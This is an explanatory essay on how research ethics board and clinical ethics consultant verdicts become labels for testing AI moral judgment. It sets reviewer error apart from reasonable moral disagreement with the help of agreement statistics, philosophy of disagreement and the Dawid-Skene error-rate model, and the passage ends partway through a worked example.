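# Separating reasonable moral disagreement from reviewer error in expert ethics labels

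## How ethics board verdicts become labels, and how often boards disagree

Expert ethics labels record specialists' moral judgments about particular cases, such as whether a study may go ahead or a treatment should stop. Researchers who test the moral judgment of AI systems can use these labels as an answer key, giving a model the same cases and counting how often its judgments match the experts'. This works well enough where the experts agree. Where they disagree, one reviewer may have misread the case, which is a reviewer error that the reviewer should acknowledge once somebody points it out. Or all the reviewers may have read the case carefully but weighed its values differently or set different thresholds for what is acceptable, which is reasonable disagreement. A good answer key would correct the errors and keep the reasonable disagreement, but a list of verdicts doesn't show which is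 which.

### What boards decide

Research ethics boards are an obvious source of such verdicts. These committees, called research ethics committees in Britain and institutional review boards in America, examine plans for research on people before the research begins. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes the English system, in which a national body, the Health Research Authority, oversees 67 boards. Each board has up to eighteen members, a mix of lay people and professionals in medicine or medical research. It meets once a month and reviews about six studies in four hours, or about forty minutes each. The researchers can attend and answer questions. A manager takes the minutes and writes the letter telling them the outcome.

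American regulations require a similar mix of people. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, quotes the rule that members must together have professional competence, diverse backgrounds, and knowledge of the law and professional standards. He also quotes criteria that a study must meet: researchers must minimize risks to participants, the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and participants must be selected equitably.

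Words like "reasonable" and "equitable" leave much to judgment. The Belmont Report, the American statement of principles on which Rosenfeld draws, states that its principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) cannot always settle a particular problem beyond dispute. Rosenfeld adds that a board has to find the balance between the welfare of individuals and the benefit to society good enough, rather than ideal, for researchers to offer the study to potential participants, who then decide for themselves. Approval therefore means that a study has passed a threshold, and two boards that agree on a study's strengths and weaknesses can still set different thresholds.

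*Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, by Angell, Sutton and colleagues, lists the four verdicts that British boards could give in 2004. "Favourable" means that the application is ethically acceptable, and "unfavourable" means that it is not. "Provisional" means that the board wants amendments or more information before it makes a final decision. "Outside remit" means that the application is not the board's responsibility under its rules.

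Only the favourable and unfavourable opinions are moral verdicts on the study as a whole. A provisional opinion postpones that verdict. A board may give one because the information sheet has a wrong telephone number, or because half the members doubt that the study should happen at all and want to hear the researchers defend it. Trace and Kolstoe describe an exercise in which provisional opinions led to both approvals and rejections of the same study. The team behind a planned trial of blood transfusion practices in preterm infants presented it to twelve English boards, which did not know they were being studied. One board approved the trial outright, one rejected it outright, and ten asked for a written response. After receiving the responses, eight of those ten approved the trial and two rejected it. All three boards that rejected the trial considered its opt-out consent (families are in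 unless they say no) ethically invalid.

A dataset built from the first round would have shown ten boards in agreement, but the requests for changes made the boards look more united than they were. Of the 66 possible pairs of boards, 45 (68%) gave the same opinion in the first round, and only 39 (59%) gave the same final opinion.

Unlike ethics boards, clinical ethics consultants advise on the care of a particular patient, often when the family and the medical team cannot agree. They may work alone or through a hospital's ethics committee. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2022) tells physicians who give such advice to act as advisers and educators, not decision makers. Nobody has to accept their recommendation, although physicians who depart from it should explain why. A consultant's recommendation can also serve as a label, but it cannot stop anything as a board's verdict can, and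 consultants may well recommend something bolder than they would choose if the decision were theirs.

### From verdict to label

A researcher who turns verdicts into labels makes several choices that readers of the finished dataset rarely see. The researcher first writes a case description short enough to give to a model, and so decides which facts later readers will have. The researcher then chooses the permitted answers, and recent evaluations in medicine tend to allow only a few. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit of five main models on sixty invented dilemmas, used a yes-or-no answer as its primary outcome. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of twelve models, surveyed physicians chose between two recommendations for each hypothetical patient. Neither study used ethics board verdicts, but a board's verdict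 would have to fit a similar format, and a provisional opinion does not fit. The researcher can count such an opinion as approval, count it as rejection, drop it or give it its own category, and each choice produces a different dataset.

Up to eighteen people may have argued over a board's verdict, and some of their disagreement is also lost before anyone records the verdict as a label. Rosenfeld notes that American boards must keep minutes that give the number of votes for and against, the basis for requiring changes or disapproving, and a summary of the disputed issues, but he also finds that worries about privacy and liability have made minutes thin. A dataset with one verdict per board includes none of these details.

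When several boards have judged the same case, the simplest way to get a single label is to take the majority verdict. The statistical argument for this assumes that each case has one right verdict and that the boards reach it independently. If each of three boards is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, because at least two boards must be wrong for the majority to be wrong. Under those assumptions, a lone dissenter is probably mistaken, and it makes sense to discard the dissent.

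Majority voting treats every minority verdict as noise, whether the dissenting board skipped a page or holds a considered view that the others do not share. A vote of two to one produces the same label as a vote of three to none. A model that sides with the dissenting board for the same good reason loses a mark. Some researchers instead keep the label distribution, the share of reviewers who gave each verdict, which preserves the mistakes as well as the dissent.

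### Eighteen applications, three boards

Much of the early British evidence on how often boards disagree came from researchers who had sent one study to many boards and were annoyed by the result. A 2006 study by Angell and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* was better controlled. Between February 2004 and February 2005, all three boards of one English health authority reviewed the same 18 applications. Each application had a lead board, whose letter went to the applicant. The other two boards received the application among their ordinary business, with nothing marking it as a dummy, though members may sometimes have guessed.

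The three boards gave the same decision on 11 applications and different decisions on 7. Ten of the 11 shared decisions were provisional opinions. The boards agreed on a final moral verdict once, when all three rejected the same application.

The seven split applications, with the label that a majority vote would give each, were these:

| Application | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Majority label |
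|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Provisional | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| 7 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable | Provisional |
| 8 | Provisional | Provisional | Favourable | Provisional |
| 9 | Unfavourable | Outside remit | Provisional | None |
| 10 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable | Provisional |
| 12 | Provisional | Outside remit | Provisional | Provisional |
| 13 | Provisional | Provisional | Unfavourable | Provisional |

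No application drew an approval from one board and a rejection from another. Every split included a provisional opinion, and under the dummy procedure, the two non-lead boards received no reply from the applicant on which to base a final decision. So the study is good evidence that boards respond differently to the same paperwork, but much weaker evidence that they reach opposite moral conclusions. Board 3 was the lone dissenter in four of the six splits that had a majority, and it rejected five applications, while the others rejected two each. This may reflect severity, a stable tendency to demand more before approving, but Board 3 also gave the study's only outright approval, and 18 cases are too few to tell.

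Angell and colleagues summed up the agreement with the kappa statistic. Jacob Cohen's version of it, for two raters, discounts the agreement that they would reach by luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of cases on which the two boards give the same verdict. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each board gave verdicts at its usual rates without looking at the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

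If two boards review the same 100 applications and each approves 80, they might both approve 70, both reject 10, and split on the remaining 20, ten in each direction. Their observed agreement, Po, is then 0.80. By chance they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each board instead approved 50 and they still split on 20, Pe would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60. The same number of splits lowers kappa more when one verdict is much more common than the other.

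Provisional opinions dominated in the English study. Angell and colleagues counted the single favourable opinion as provisional when calculating agreement, and reported a kappa of 0.286. Their published decisions include verdicts from three boards on each application, which gives three pairs per application and 54 pairs in total. Of these, 41 (76%) match, but chance alone would produce about 66% agreement because provisional opinions were so common. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.06 to 0.73, or from slightly worse than chance to fairly strong agreement, so the figure is too fragile to quote as the rate at which ethics boards agree.

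A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not explain the splits, because kappa depends only on the counts of matching and differing verdicts. The two boards that split on 20 of 100 applications might share the same standards, with each board carelessly misreading and rejecting ten sound applications. Or neither board might have made a mistake. One could be stricter about consent and have rejected ten applications that are weak on consent, while the other is stricter about physical risk and rejected ten that are risky. Both explanations produce the same table and the same kappa of 0.375. Some of the 80 matching verdicts may also be wrong, since two boards can overlook the same flaw.

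Angell and colleagues ended by asking for research into whether such disparities come from differences in moral judgment, which might be unavoidable or even desirable, or from irrationality, carelessness and conflicts of interest, which boards ought to reduce. Rosenfeld makes a similar distinction. He expects some variation from small groups of people with different experience, but he objects to arbitrary variation and is just as troubled by boards that agree when they should not.

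### Consultants and the same seven patients

There is at least as much evidence of disagreement among clinical ethics consultants. In a study published in *JAMA* in 1993, Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking gave a questionnaire to people at an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation (154 subjects, with a response rate of 77%). Of those who answered, 81% sat on ethics committees and 62% were ethics consultants. Respondents said what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment for seven hypothetical patients in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but shows no sign of awareness. The cases differed in what the patient had stated in an advance directive and in what the family wanted.

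Respondents broadly agreed about one of the seven patients. That patient had an advance directive to stop treatment, the family wanted the same, and 93% of respondents recommended stopping all treatment. Recommendations for the other six varied considerably. The patient's wishes mattered to respondents, but none followed the advance directive in every case. Family wishes, the use of resources, legal constraints and respondents' own preferences about such treatment also influenced their recommendations.

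A vignette of this sort leaves less room for misreading than a full research protocol does, and some of the variation surely reflects differences in values. How much weight a family's wishes should have against a written directive is a moral question on which careful people differ. The influence of personal preference is harder to classify. A consultant who lets her own feelings about life support affect her advice to a stranger may be making a mistake by her own standards, or she may hold a moral view that shapes both her own preferences and her advice. Fox and Stocking could not use the guidelines they examined to settle such questions, because they found them generally too equivocal for judging the recommendations.

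Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media, reports on a study of the references that clinical ethicists rely on. Two of the most cited were statements by professional societies on potentially inappropriate treatment, which they define differently. Depending on which statement they cite, two ethicists can reach different recommendations about withdrawing life support, each backed by a professional consensus. If two consultants split in this way, a majority vote would still mark one of them wrong.

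### Two rejections

In a simple invented case, a hospital wants to compare two standard drip fluids in its emergency department. Many patients will be too ill to consent when they arrive, so page 14 of the protocol requires the researchers to ask the patient or a relative for consent within a day and to remove anyone who refuses. Three ethics boards review the plan.

The first board approves the plan. The second board rejects it because its members, none of whom read page 14, mistakenly believe the researchers never ask for consent. The third board read page 14 and accepts that both fluids are in ordinary use, but rejects the plan because its members hold that nobody should enter an experiment before agreeing to it.

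The dataset records one approval and two rejections, so the majority label is "reject". If someone shows page 14 to the second board, and it has no other objection, it will approve and the label will change to "approve". The third board, which has made no mistake that anyone could show it, will still reject after seeing the same page. Any measure of agreement would count these two boards as agreeing. What further evidence, or what assumptions about how boards behave, would allow someone who has only the verdicts to tell the two rejections apart?

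## What makes a moral verdict a mistake

Of the two boards that rejected the drip study, only the one that skipped page 14 made a mistake. Its members should accept this once they see the page, but proud reviewers don't always admit a mistake, and timid ones may give up a sound objection because a senior colleague disapproves. A reviewer's admission is good evidence of an error, but a verdict can be mistaken even if nobody admits it.

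The mistake must also change the verdict. Suppose the board that skipped page 14 would have rejected the study anyway, because it thought the trial too small to produce a useful result. Its letter to the researchers would contain a false statement, but correcting it would not change the label. A careless board can also reach a sound verdict by luck. If a board approves the drip study without opening the protocol, it has done its job badly, but nobody could discover this from the label.

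### Errors and disagreements

Boards can diverge in at least eight ways, five of which are errors. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of divergence | Example | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Error: misreading the facts | A board rejects the drip study because it believes the researchers never ask for consent. | Page 14 of the protocol |
| Error: misapplying a binding rule | The rules let people consent for themselves from the age of 16. A board rejects a survey of 17-year-olds because the researchers will not ask their parents. | The text of the rule |
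| Error: overlooking a required criterion | The rules require boards to check that researchers select participants fairly. A board approves a risky trial without asking why it recruits only at a homeless shelter. | The question that the board forgot to ask |
| Error: faulty inference | Each of ten biopsies carries a 1% risk of serious bleeding. A board approves the study because it takes the total risk to be 1%. | The correct calculation |
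| Error: departing from one's own standard | A board that has always allowed payments of up to £50 rejects a payment of £40 as too high. | The board's earlier decisions |
| Disagreement: different weights | Two boards agree about what a study will achieve by deceiving its volunteers. One cares more about honesty and rejects it. | A moral argument, if anything |
| Disagreement: different thresholds | Two boards agree that 1 in 50 volunteers will faint. Only one of them considers that risk reasonable. | A more exact standard |
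| Disagreement: local circumstances | A study requires weekly hospital visits. A city board approves it, but a rural board rejects it because patients there would have to drive for three hours. | Home visits |

The biopsy example shows how an apparent moral disagreement can result from an error. If the ten biopsies are independent, a participant's chance of at least one serious bleed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A board that has done this calculation and one that has not may both use the phrase "acceptable risk" while judging different risks. Once they all know the risk is 9.6%, some boards might still approve the study, and any remaining disagreement would be about how much risk is acceptable.

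The hardest error to establish is that reviewers have departed from their own standard, because a standard can change for a good reason. The board that rejects the £40 payment may have learned that such payments led earlier volunteers to hide their illnesses. In that case it has a new standard, and its old decisions may need reconsidering instead. Without such a reason, the board has treated like cases differently, which is a mistake whichever standard is right. Researchers can look for these departures by giving reviewers the same case twice.

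The rural and city boards may not disagree about morality. Both might say that three hours is too far for a sick person to drive every week and that twenty minutes is fine. They judged two different situations that share a protocol. If the case description in the dataset omits the location, the two verdicts will look contradictory, and a model cannot get both right.

### When the rule is vague

Many real splits between reviewers are harder to classify as error or reasonable disagreement, especially when they depend on the meaning of a vague rule. Trace and Kolstoe analysed an exercise in which fifteen English boards reviewed the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Eight of the boards raised the collection of human tissue, which in Britain falls under the Human Tissue Act, and the boards interpreted the word "storage" in the Act differently. Trace and Kolstoe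 count this as inconsistency in applying guidance, but it is unclear whether any board was wrong.

Suppose a laboratory keeps samples in a fridge overnight and destroys them in the morning. One board considers this storage and another doesn't. If the regulator has published guidance that settles the point, the board that departs from it has misapplied a binding rule. If no guidance exists, both readings may be defensible, and the split looks more like a difference in thresholds for what counts as storage. If a board chose a defensible reading in March and the regulator chose the other one in June, the board's verdict was not a mistake, but anyone who uses it as a label today should know that the rule has changed.

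Some vague rules come with vague definitions. American regulations define "minimal risk" by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations. But a child on a dangerous street faces greater daily risks than a child in a quiet suburb, and boards may reasonably disagree about whose daily life to use. One board member told the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman that boards had "absolutely no guidance" on what counts as a slight increase over minimal risk in studies of children.

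An institutional review board (IRB) that classified open-heart surgery as minimal risk would be making an error, even though nobody can say exactly where minimal risk ends. Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* accepts that different research settings may require different evaluations of risk, but treats variation as a problem when it comes from misunderstanding or ignorance of the regulations. To apply that distinction to a vague rule, someone has to decide which readings are permissible before checking whether a board chose one of them. That decision is also partly a moral judgment, so people who agree about everything a board did may still disagree about whether it made an error.

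### Why careful people differ

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of why people can still disagree after careful thought. He called the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* describes them as factors that explain why reasonable people in a diverse society are likely to hold different, often incompatible, conceptions of the good.

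Rawls listed six burdens in *Political Liberalism* (1993), and all six apply to the drip study. Evidence about how patients feel when they learn that they were enrolled in a trial while unconscious may be mixed and hard to assess. Reviewers who agree that consent and medical knowledge both matter may give them different weights. Concepts such as "reasonable risk" are vague and require interpretation in hard cases. Reviewers' experiences also differ, and a nurse who has watched patients die because doctors lacked evidence may weigh the same facts differently from a man whose mother was once an unwitting research subject. Different kinds of moral considerations on both sides make an overall assessment difficult. No institution can make room for every value, so a board that protects one will sometimes have to give up another.

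None of the burdens of judgment involves carelessness. Rawls separated them from prejudice, self-interest and wilfulness, which also cause disagreement but don't make it reasonable. A board that rejects a rival hospital's trial out of jealousy can't appeal to the burdens of judgment, even if someone else could have rejected the trial for a good reason.

Rawls was explaining why generations of free discussion had failed to remove disagreement between whole religious and philosophical outlooks on life. English boards spend about forty minutes on a study, and a split that would disappear after another hour of reading is not yet evidence of such deep disagreement. The burdens of judgment make it likely that careful boards will still disagree about some studies, but they cannot establish that any particular split is of this kind, and they do little to excuse a reviewer who missed part of the material.

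Rawls responded to this kind of disagreement by looking for political principles that everyone could accept for their own reasons. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* describes such a conception as a module that fits into many reasonable but irreconcilable outlooks. A code of research ethics might do something similar for boards, since members with different philosophies could all agree to apply it.

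### Can both boards be right?

Two boards read the drip study carefully, and one approved it while the other rejected it. They disagree about whether it is acceptable to enroll these patients before they consent. If that question has one correct answer for everyone, one of the boards is wrong, however careful it was.

In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, Kölbel asks whether this conclusion is avoidable. He defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. His examples are mostly about taste. In one, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, Felicity thinks the opposite, and both have looked at plenty of paintings. It seems that each may hold the view she ought to hold.

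Kölbel then gives a short proof that this is impossible. In the drip study, if the claim about consent is true, the board that rejected the study believes something untrue, and if the claim is false, the board that approved it does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one board is mistaken either way. The same proof works for any disagreement, so no disagreement is faultless.

One can accept the proof and still excuse both boards. On a view that Kölbel calls mitigated realism, one party has a false belief, but both have considered enough of the evidence and made no error in reasoning about it that they should have avoided. Hills similarly argues in *Faultless Moral Disagreement* that moral facts are compatible with faultless moral disagreement, provided that "faultless" describes how people reached their beliefs. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) offers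 a new version of the idea that one party may believe something false while both follow the norms for forming beliefs.

Kölbel finds it puzzling that one of the two thinkers could end up with a falsehood if both are fully informed and reason perfectly. Surely, he says, a flawless thinker would have been more cautious and formed no view. This is a fair challenge to someone arguing about painters, but a board has less room for caution. It can ask the researchers for more information, but it must eventually approve or reject the study, and members who are only 60% sure that a study is unacceptable may have good reason to reject it. Similarly, a doctor with incomplete test results can choose the best treatment available and still be wrong about the disease. Kölbel's challenge has more force when no evidence is missing and the boards differ only about how much prior consent matters. Defenders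 of a single moral truth then have to explain what one of the boards failed to see.

Kölbel proposes revising the rule about mistakes so that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true in one's own perspective. A person's perspective is the standpoint appropriate for judging that person's beliefs. People with different perspectives can then contradict each other without either being mistaken. His reason is that some concepts tie a belief to features of the person who holds it. For example, someone who believes that sardines are tasty should normally want to eat them, and since palates differ, it would be crazy to demand that everyone agree.

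It is less clear that ethics verdicts work like this. Kölbel names moral value as a candidate for faultless disagreement, but he argues mainly from taste. Unlike a person who refuses sardines, a board that approves a trial exposes other people to its risks. The board that insists on prior consent presumably thinks the approving board has wronged the patients, not just that its preferences differ. Defending the comparison with taste would take a separate argument that moral standards vary between people as tastes do.

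Kölbel objects that treating a verdict as a report of the board's standards confuses two beliefs that people normally keep apart. On that reading, "we reject this" means "our standards rule it out", and two boards that disagree could both be right because they are talking about different things. Yet someone who changes his mind about Matisse can say that he was right on Monday about what he preferred but wrong about which painter was better. A board that comes to regret a rejection would probably say something similar. A label distribution does report what boards think, but it does not follow that the boards were only reporting their standards.

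These theories largely agree about careless errors. In Kölbel's example, Bob thinks one actress is prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looked like. He has made a mistake even though the question is one of taste, and a photograph might correct it. Likewise, the board that skipped page 14 has made a mistake whether there is one moral truth, several or none. The theories differ over the disagreements between careful reviewers that remain after the careless errors are found.

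Even then, declaring a disagreement faultless too soon is unwise. Kölbel discusses the philosopher Huw Price's argument that people benefit from assuming that a disagreement means somebody is wrong, because this gives them a reason to argue, and so to exchange evidence and catch each other's mistakes. Kölbel agrees about these benefits but thinks the assumption should not cover every subject. For ethics labels, it seems sensible to look for a mistake first, and to call a split reasonable only if a proper search finds none.

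### False verdicts and unreasonable ones

A verdict is false if it differs from the right answer, assuming there is one, and unreasonable if the reviewer reached it badly. If delayed consent is acceptable, the board that insists on prior consent has reached a false verdict reasonably, and the board that approved the study without opening the protocol has reached a true one unreasonably.

To correct a label, someone has to show that the verdict is unreasonable, meaning that it rests on a mistake the reviewer should acknowledge. Proof that the verdict is false would be better, but nobody can give it without relying on the disputed moral judgments. An editor who changes a careful board's label because he thinks the board's view of consent is false is only giving his own judgment more weight than its members'.

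Finding a mistake in a verdict doesn't always show what the verdict should have been. The board that skipped page 14 may read it and dislike the plan for asking relatives. If nobody can ask the board to reconsider, dropping its verdict is safer than reversing it.

If each case has one right answer, keeping every careful verdict leaves some false labels in the dataset, and a model that gives the right answer will lose marks when scored against them. Someone who believes in moral truth may regret this, but is in no better position than anyone else to identify the false labels.

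### Should boards agree?

Ethicists and officials have argued for years about how much boards should agree. The dispute matters for labels because whether a verdict is an error depends partly on the board's job.

Moore and Donnelly (2018), in *The job of 'ethics committees'*, distinguish between checking whether a proposal is consistent with the applicable code and judging whether it is ethically acceptable. They argue that authorities should give boards only the checking, for reasons of practicality, publicity and the separation of powers. Separation of powers here means that the people who make the rules should not also decide cases under them. On their account, a board that judges ethical acceptability must be free to revise its standards whenever this would be an ethical improvement, so it inevitably both makes the rules and decides cases under them.

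If boards took this advice, errors would be easier to prove. Suppose the code permits delayed consent in emergencies. The board that insists on prior consent would have misapplied the code, whatever the merits of its moral view, and an administrator could correct it. But the corrected verdict would only reflect what the code allows. If a model matched that verdict, this would show knowledge of the code, which is useful but is not the same as moral judgment. If the code were bad, every board would also agree on bad labels. Moore and Donnelly reject the danger of bad codes as an argument for ethical review. They may be right about how to organize boards, but bad codes would still be a problem for anyone who uses the verdicts as moral labels.

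Checking against a code would still leave some disagreement, because boards would have to interpret words like "storage" and "reasonable". Schaefer (2016), in *Code-consistent ethics review*, defends a hybrid of code-checking and moral judgment. Verdicts from a hybrid board could make good labels if the board recorded whether each one rested on a breach of the code or a moral objection, since an outsider can check an alleged breach against the text.

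The philosopher Julian Savulescu responded to Moore and Donnelly by arguing that boards should become more expert. Expertise should reduce some kinds of error. A statistician would catch the biopsy miscalculation, and a lawyer might know that 17-year-olds can consent for themselves. But expertise is much less likely to settle how much prior consent matters. The clinical ethics consultants whom Fox and Stocking surveyed had plenty of relevant experience and still gave very different advice about the same patients.

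Trace and Kolstoe broadly agree with Savulescu about expertise, though for a different reason. In *Reviewing code consistency is important* (2018), their reply to the debate, they argue that boards must also judge a study's scientific justification, its methods and the competence of its researchers. They had analysed the English exercises in which many boards review the same study, and they report that the boards' decisions were becoming more consistent but the reasons in their minutes still varied widely. Both had served on boards, and Kolstoe chaired two. In their earlier paper, they concede that consistency with a code is easier to achieve but argue that new research keeps raising moral problems that the code does not readily answer.

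This is a good objection to a purely administrative board, because no committee can write rules for every future experiment. It is a weaker defense of the variation that already exists. Some scientific questions have checkable answers. If two boards disagree about whether a trial has enough participants to detect the effect under study, at least one may have miscalculated. But whether the expected knowledge justifies the trial is partly a question of value, and two boards with the same calculation may still answer it differently.

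*Should research ethics committees be told how to think?* (Sayers, 2007) questions whether consistent ethical decisions are desirable or feasible. Sayers, who chaired a London board, was responding to an advisory group that wanted the Department of Health to deal with excessive inconsistency. The doubt is reasonable where boards weigh values differently, because officials could make boards agree by imposing one set of weights without improving any decision. It applies much less to inconsistency caused by errors. Nobody benefits when one board misses a page of the protocol that another reads, and a health department can require boards to read the protocol without dictating how they judge it.

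Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) give a more developed defence of variation in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*. They describe a dilemma for anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. An algorithmic process guarantees consistency but excludes many morally relevant factors, whereas discretion lets those factors in but leads to inconsistent decisions. They compare ethics review with criminal sentencing and choose discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

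The comparison works best for different cases that a rigid rule would treat alike. Two burglars may deserve different sentences because one was desperate and the other was bored, and a judge with discretion can take this into account. But when twelve boards review the same protocol, any split that local circumstances don't explain must come from the boards or from how the review went. One board may have noticed a relevant factor that the others missed, but discretion also allows tiredness, dislike of the researcher and the opinions of a loud member to affect the verdict.

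A written explanation would help outsiders tell reasonable disagreement from reviewer error. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, a 2026 review, recommends that research ethics boards explain how they weighed competing principles and cite the exact provision behind each requirement. Boards could do this without giving up their discretion.

### Community values or local habits

American boards often defend their differences as reflecting their communities. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (Klitzman, 2011) reports on two-hour telephone interviews with 46 people, most of them board chairs, from 34 institutions. All favoured local review over central review, and several argued that a local board was needed to represent local values. One administrator worried that a distant board might approve something offensive to the culture of a place like Timbuktu. Yet none of them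 gave a clear example of two American communities with different values.

A chair in a rural area came closest to describing a difference in values. He had found it harder to recruit patients for invasive studies there than in the city where he trained, but he put this down mainly to unfamiliarity with research and added that some people would have to drive three hours to take part. Differences in knowledge or distance may well justify a different verdict, but they are not differences in values.

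The interviewees had better examples of local knowledge. In one case, researchers wanted to study parenting skills among young mothers without family support, but they chose a private hospital that did not treat the poor mothers who stood to benefit most. A local board knew this and urged them to recruit elsewhere as well. A board in another state could have read the same protocol carefully, missed the problem, and approved the study on a false assumption. Using the local board's objection as a label would be unfair to a model unless the case description said which patients the hospital treated.

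A verdict influenced by what a board knows about the researcher is harder to classify. At one institution, a vice-dean pressed the board to approve his study, and the board reviewed his later proposals more cautiously. His conduct may be good evidence of how he will treat participants, but it may also have annoyed the board. Klitzman asks whether boards should judge each protocol on its own merits, as journals do when they hide authors' names from reviewers.

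Other differences looked more like habit. Interviewees described some boards as "nitpicky" and others as "user-friendly", and attributed this to the chair, vocal members and the institution's history. Several boards had become more cautious after federal audits or research shutdowns, or because they feared them. One chair insisted that distance makes it harder for a board to judge risks and benefits, but also said that institutions in his own research consortium differed over little except wording.

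Klitzman did not observe any meetings or examine the boards' records, so his study is better evidence of how boards explain their differences than of what causes them. The interviewees also worked for local boards and had an interest in keeping them. They did not give a clear example of community values. Such values may still exist, but a board's appeal to its community needs other support.

Comparing boards within and between communities would be a good start. If boards in the same town split on 10 of 100 protocols and boards in different towns split on 30, the town may matter. If the figures are 29 and 30, it probably doesn't. The three boards that Angell and colleagues compared served a single health authority, so regional differences cannot explain their splits, although districts within the authority may have had different values.

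A pattern between towns would not by itself show that boards follow their communities' values, because neighbouring boards may share lawyers, training or memories of the same audit. Researchers could also ask residents what they think about delayed consent, for example, and see whether their answers predict which boards reject it. A board that follows its community should keep doing so when it gets a new chair. It should also differ from other boards mainly on studies that involve the value in question, not on the layout of every information sheet. If a board became strict the month after an audit, the audit is a more likely cause than the community's values.

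Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, asks whom, if anyone, a board's community members represent. Boards sometimes point to these members as their link with local opinion. A retired teacher who has lived in a town for forty years may know it well, but she is one person, and her neighbours did not elect her.

A value is easier to recognize when an institution has declared it in advance. *IRBs handle religious ethical conflicts*, a trade press report, describes a medical school that shares one board with several hospitals, one of them Catholic. When the Catholic hospital's ethical philosophy prevents a proposal from going ahead there, a specialist board reviews it without that hospital's representatives. Someone who knew the hospital's teaching could predict which proposals would take this route before anyone voted. But the people who live around the hospital may not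 share its value.

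## Estimating each board's error rates when the right verdict is unknown

Finding out that a board skipped page 14 requires reading its letter or talking to its members, but a researcher who builds a dataset of ethics labels may have only the verdicts. Medical statisticians have long faced a similar problem, because doctors who assess the same patient often disagree and there may be no way to check who is right. One of their solutions is to estimate each doctor's error rate from the pattern of agreement among the doctors.

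### A model for patient records

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) starts with the errors that enter a patient's record. Its model estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, describes the original setting as coding what doctors say about patient histories. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes one of Dawid and Skene's examples, in which five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

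The same model can apply to ethics verdicts, with boards in place of anaesthetists, cases in place of patients, and the right verdict in place of the patient's true fitness for surgery. Anyone who uses it this way assumes that each case has exactly one right verdict, and a single right answer is easier to accept for fitness for surgery than for delayed consent.

The simplest version allows two verdicts, approve and reject, and two kinds of case, approvable and non-approvable. It needs two sorts of numbers. One is the share of all cases that are approvable, which also serves as the prior chance that any particular case is approvable before anyone looks at the votes. In the example that follows, it is 0.6. The others make up an error-rate table for each board:

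| Board | Approves an approvable case | Rejects an approvable case | Approves a non-approvable case | Rejects a non-approvable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A single accuracy score would hide much of this. Board 2 gives the right verdict on 76% of all cases and Board 3 on 78%, but Board 2 more often approves what it should reject, while Board 3 more often rejects what it should approve. Board 3 may simply apply a stricter standard, which is not an error in itself, but the table has no separate entry for strictness.

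The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the right verdict on a case, one board's mistake doesn't change how likely another board is to make one. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of such methods, notes that this assumption makes Dawid and Skene's model a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. Real boards may all misjudge the same hard case, and a post on the Stan forum, *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, warns that such correlated mistakes make the model's conclusions look too certain.

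Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the probability of all the observed votes, called the likelihood. In slightly different notation, it is:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the verdict of board j on case i, πₖ is the share of cases whose right verdict is k, and θⱼ(k, v) is the entry in board j's table for giving verdict v when the right verdict is k. The symbol ∏ means "multiply" and Σ means "add". For each case and each possible right verdict, the formula multiplies the share of cases with that right verdict by the probability of each vote the boards cast. Because the right verdict is unknown, it adds the results for all possible verdicts, then multiplies these sums across all the cases. On this approach, the best estimates are the shares and tables that make L as large as possible.

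### One case by hand

Suppose that Boards 1 and 2 approve a case and Board 3 rejects it. If the case is approvable, the boards vote this way with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3. Multiplying by the prior chance gives:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.1296

If the case is non-approvable, the same calculation gives:

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0216

The probability that the case is approvable is therefore 0.1296 / (0.1296 + 0.0216), or 0.857.

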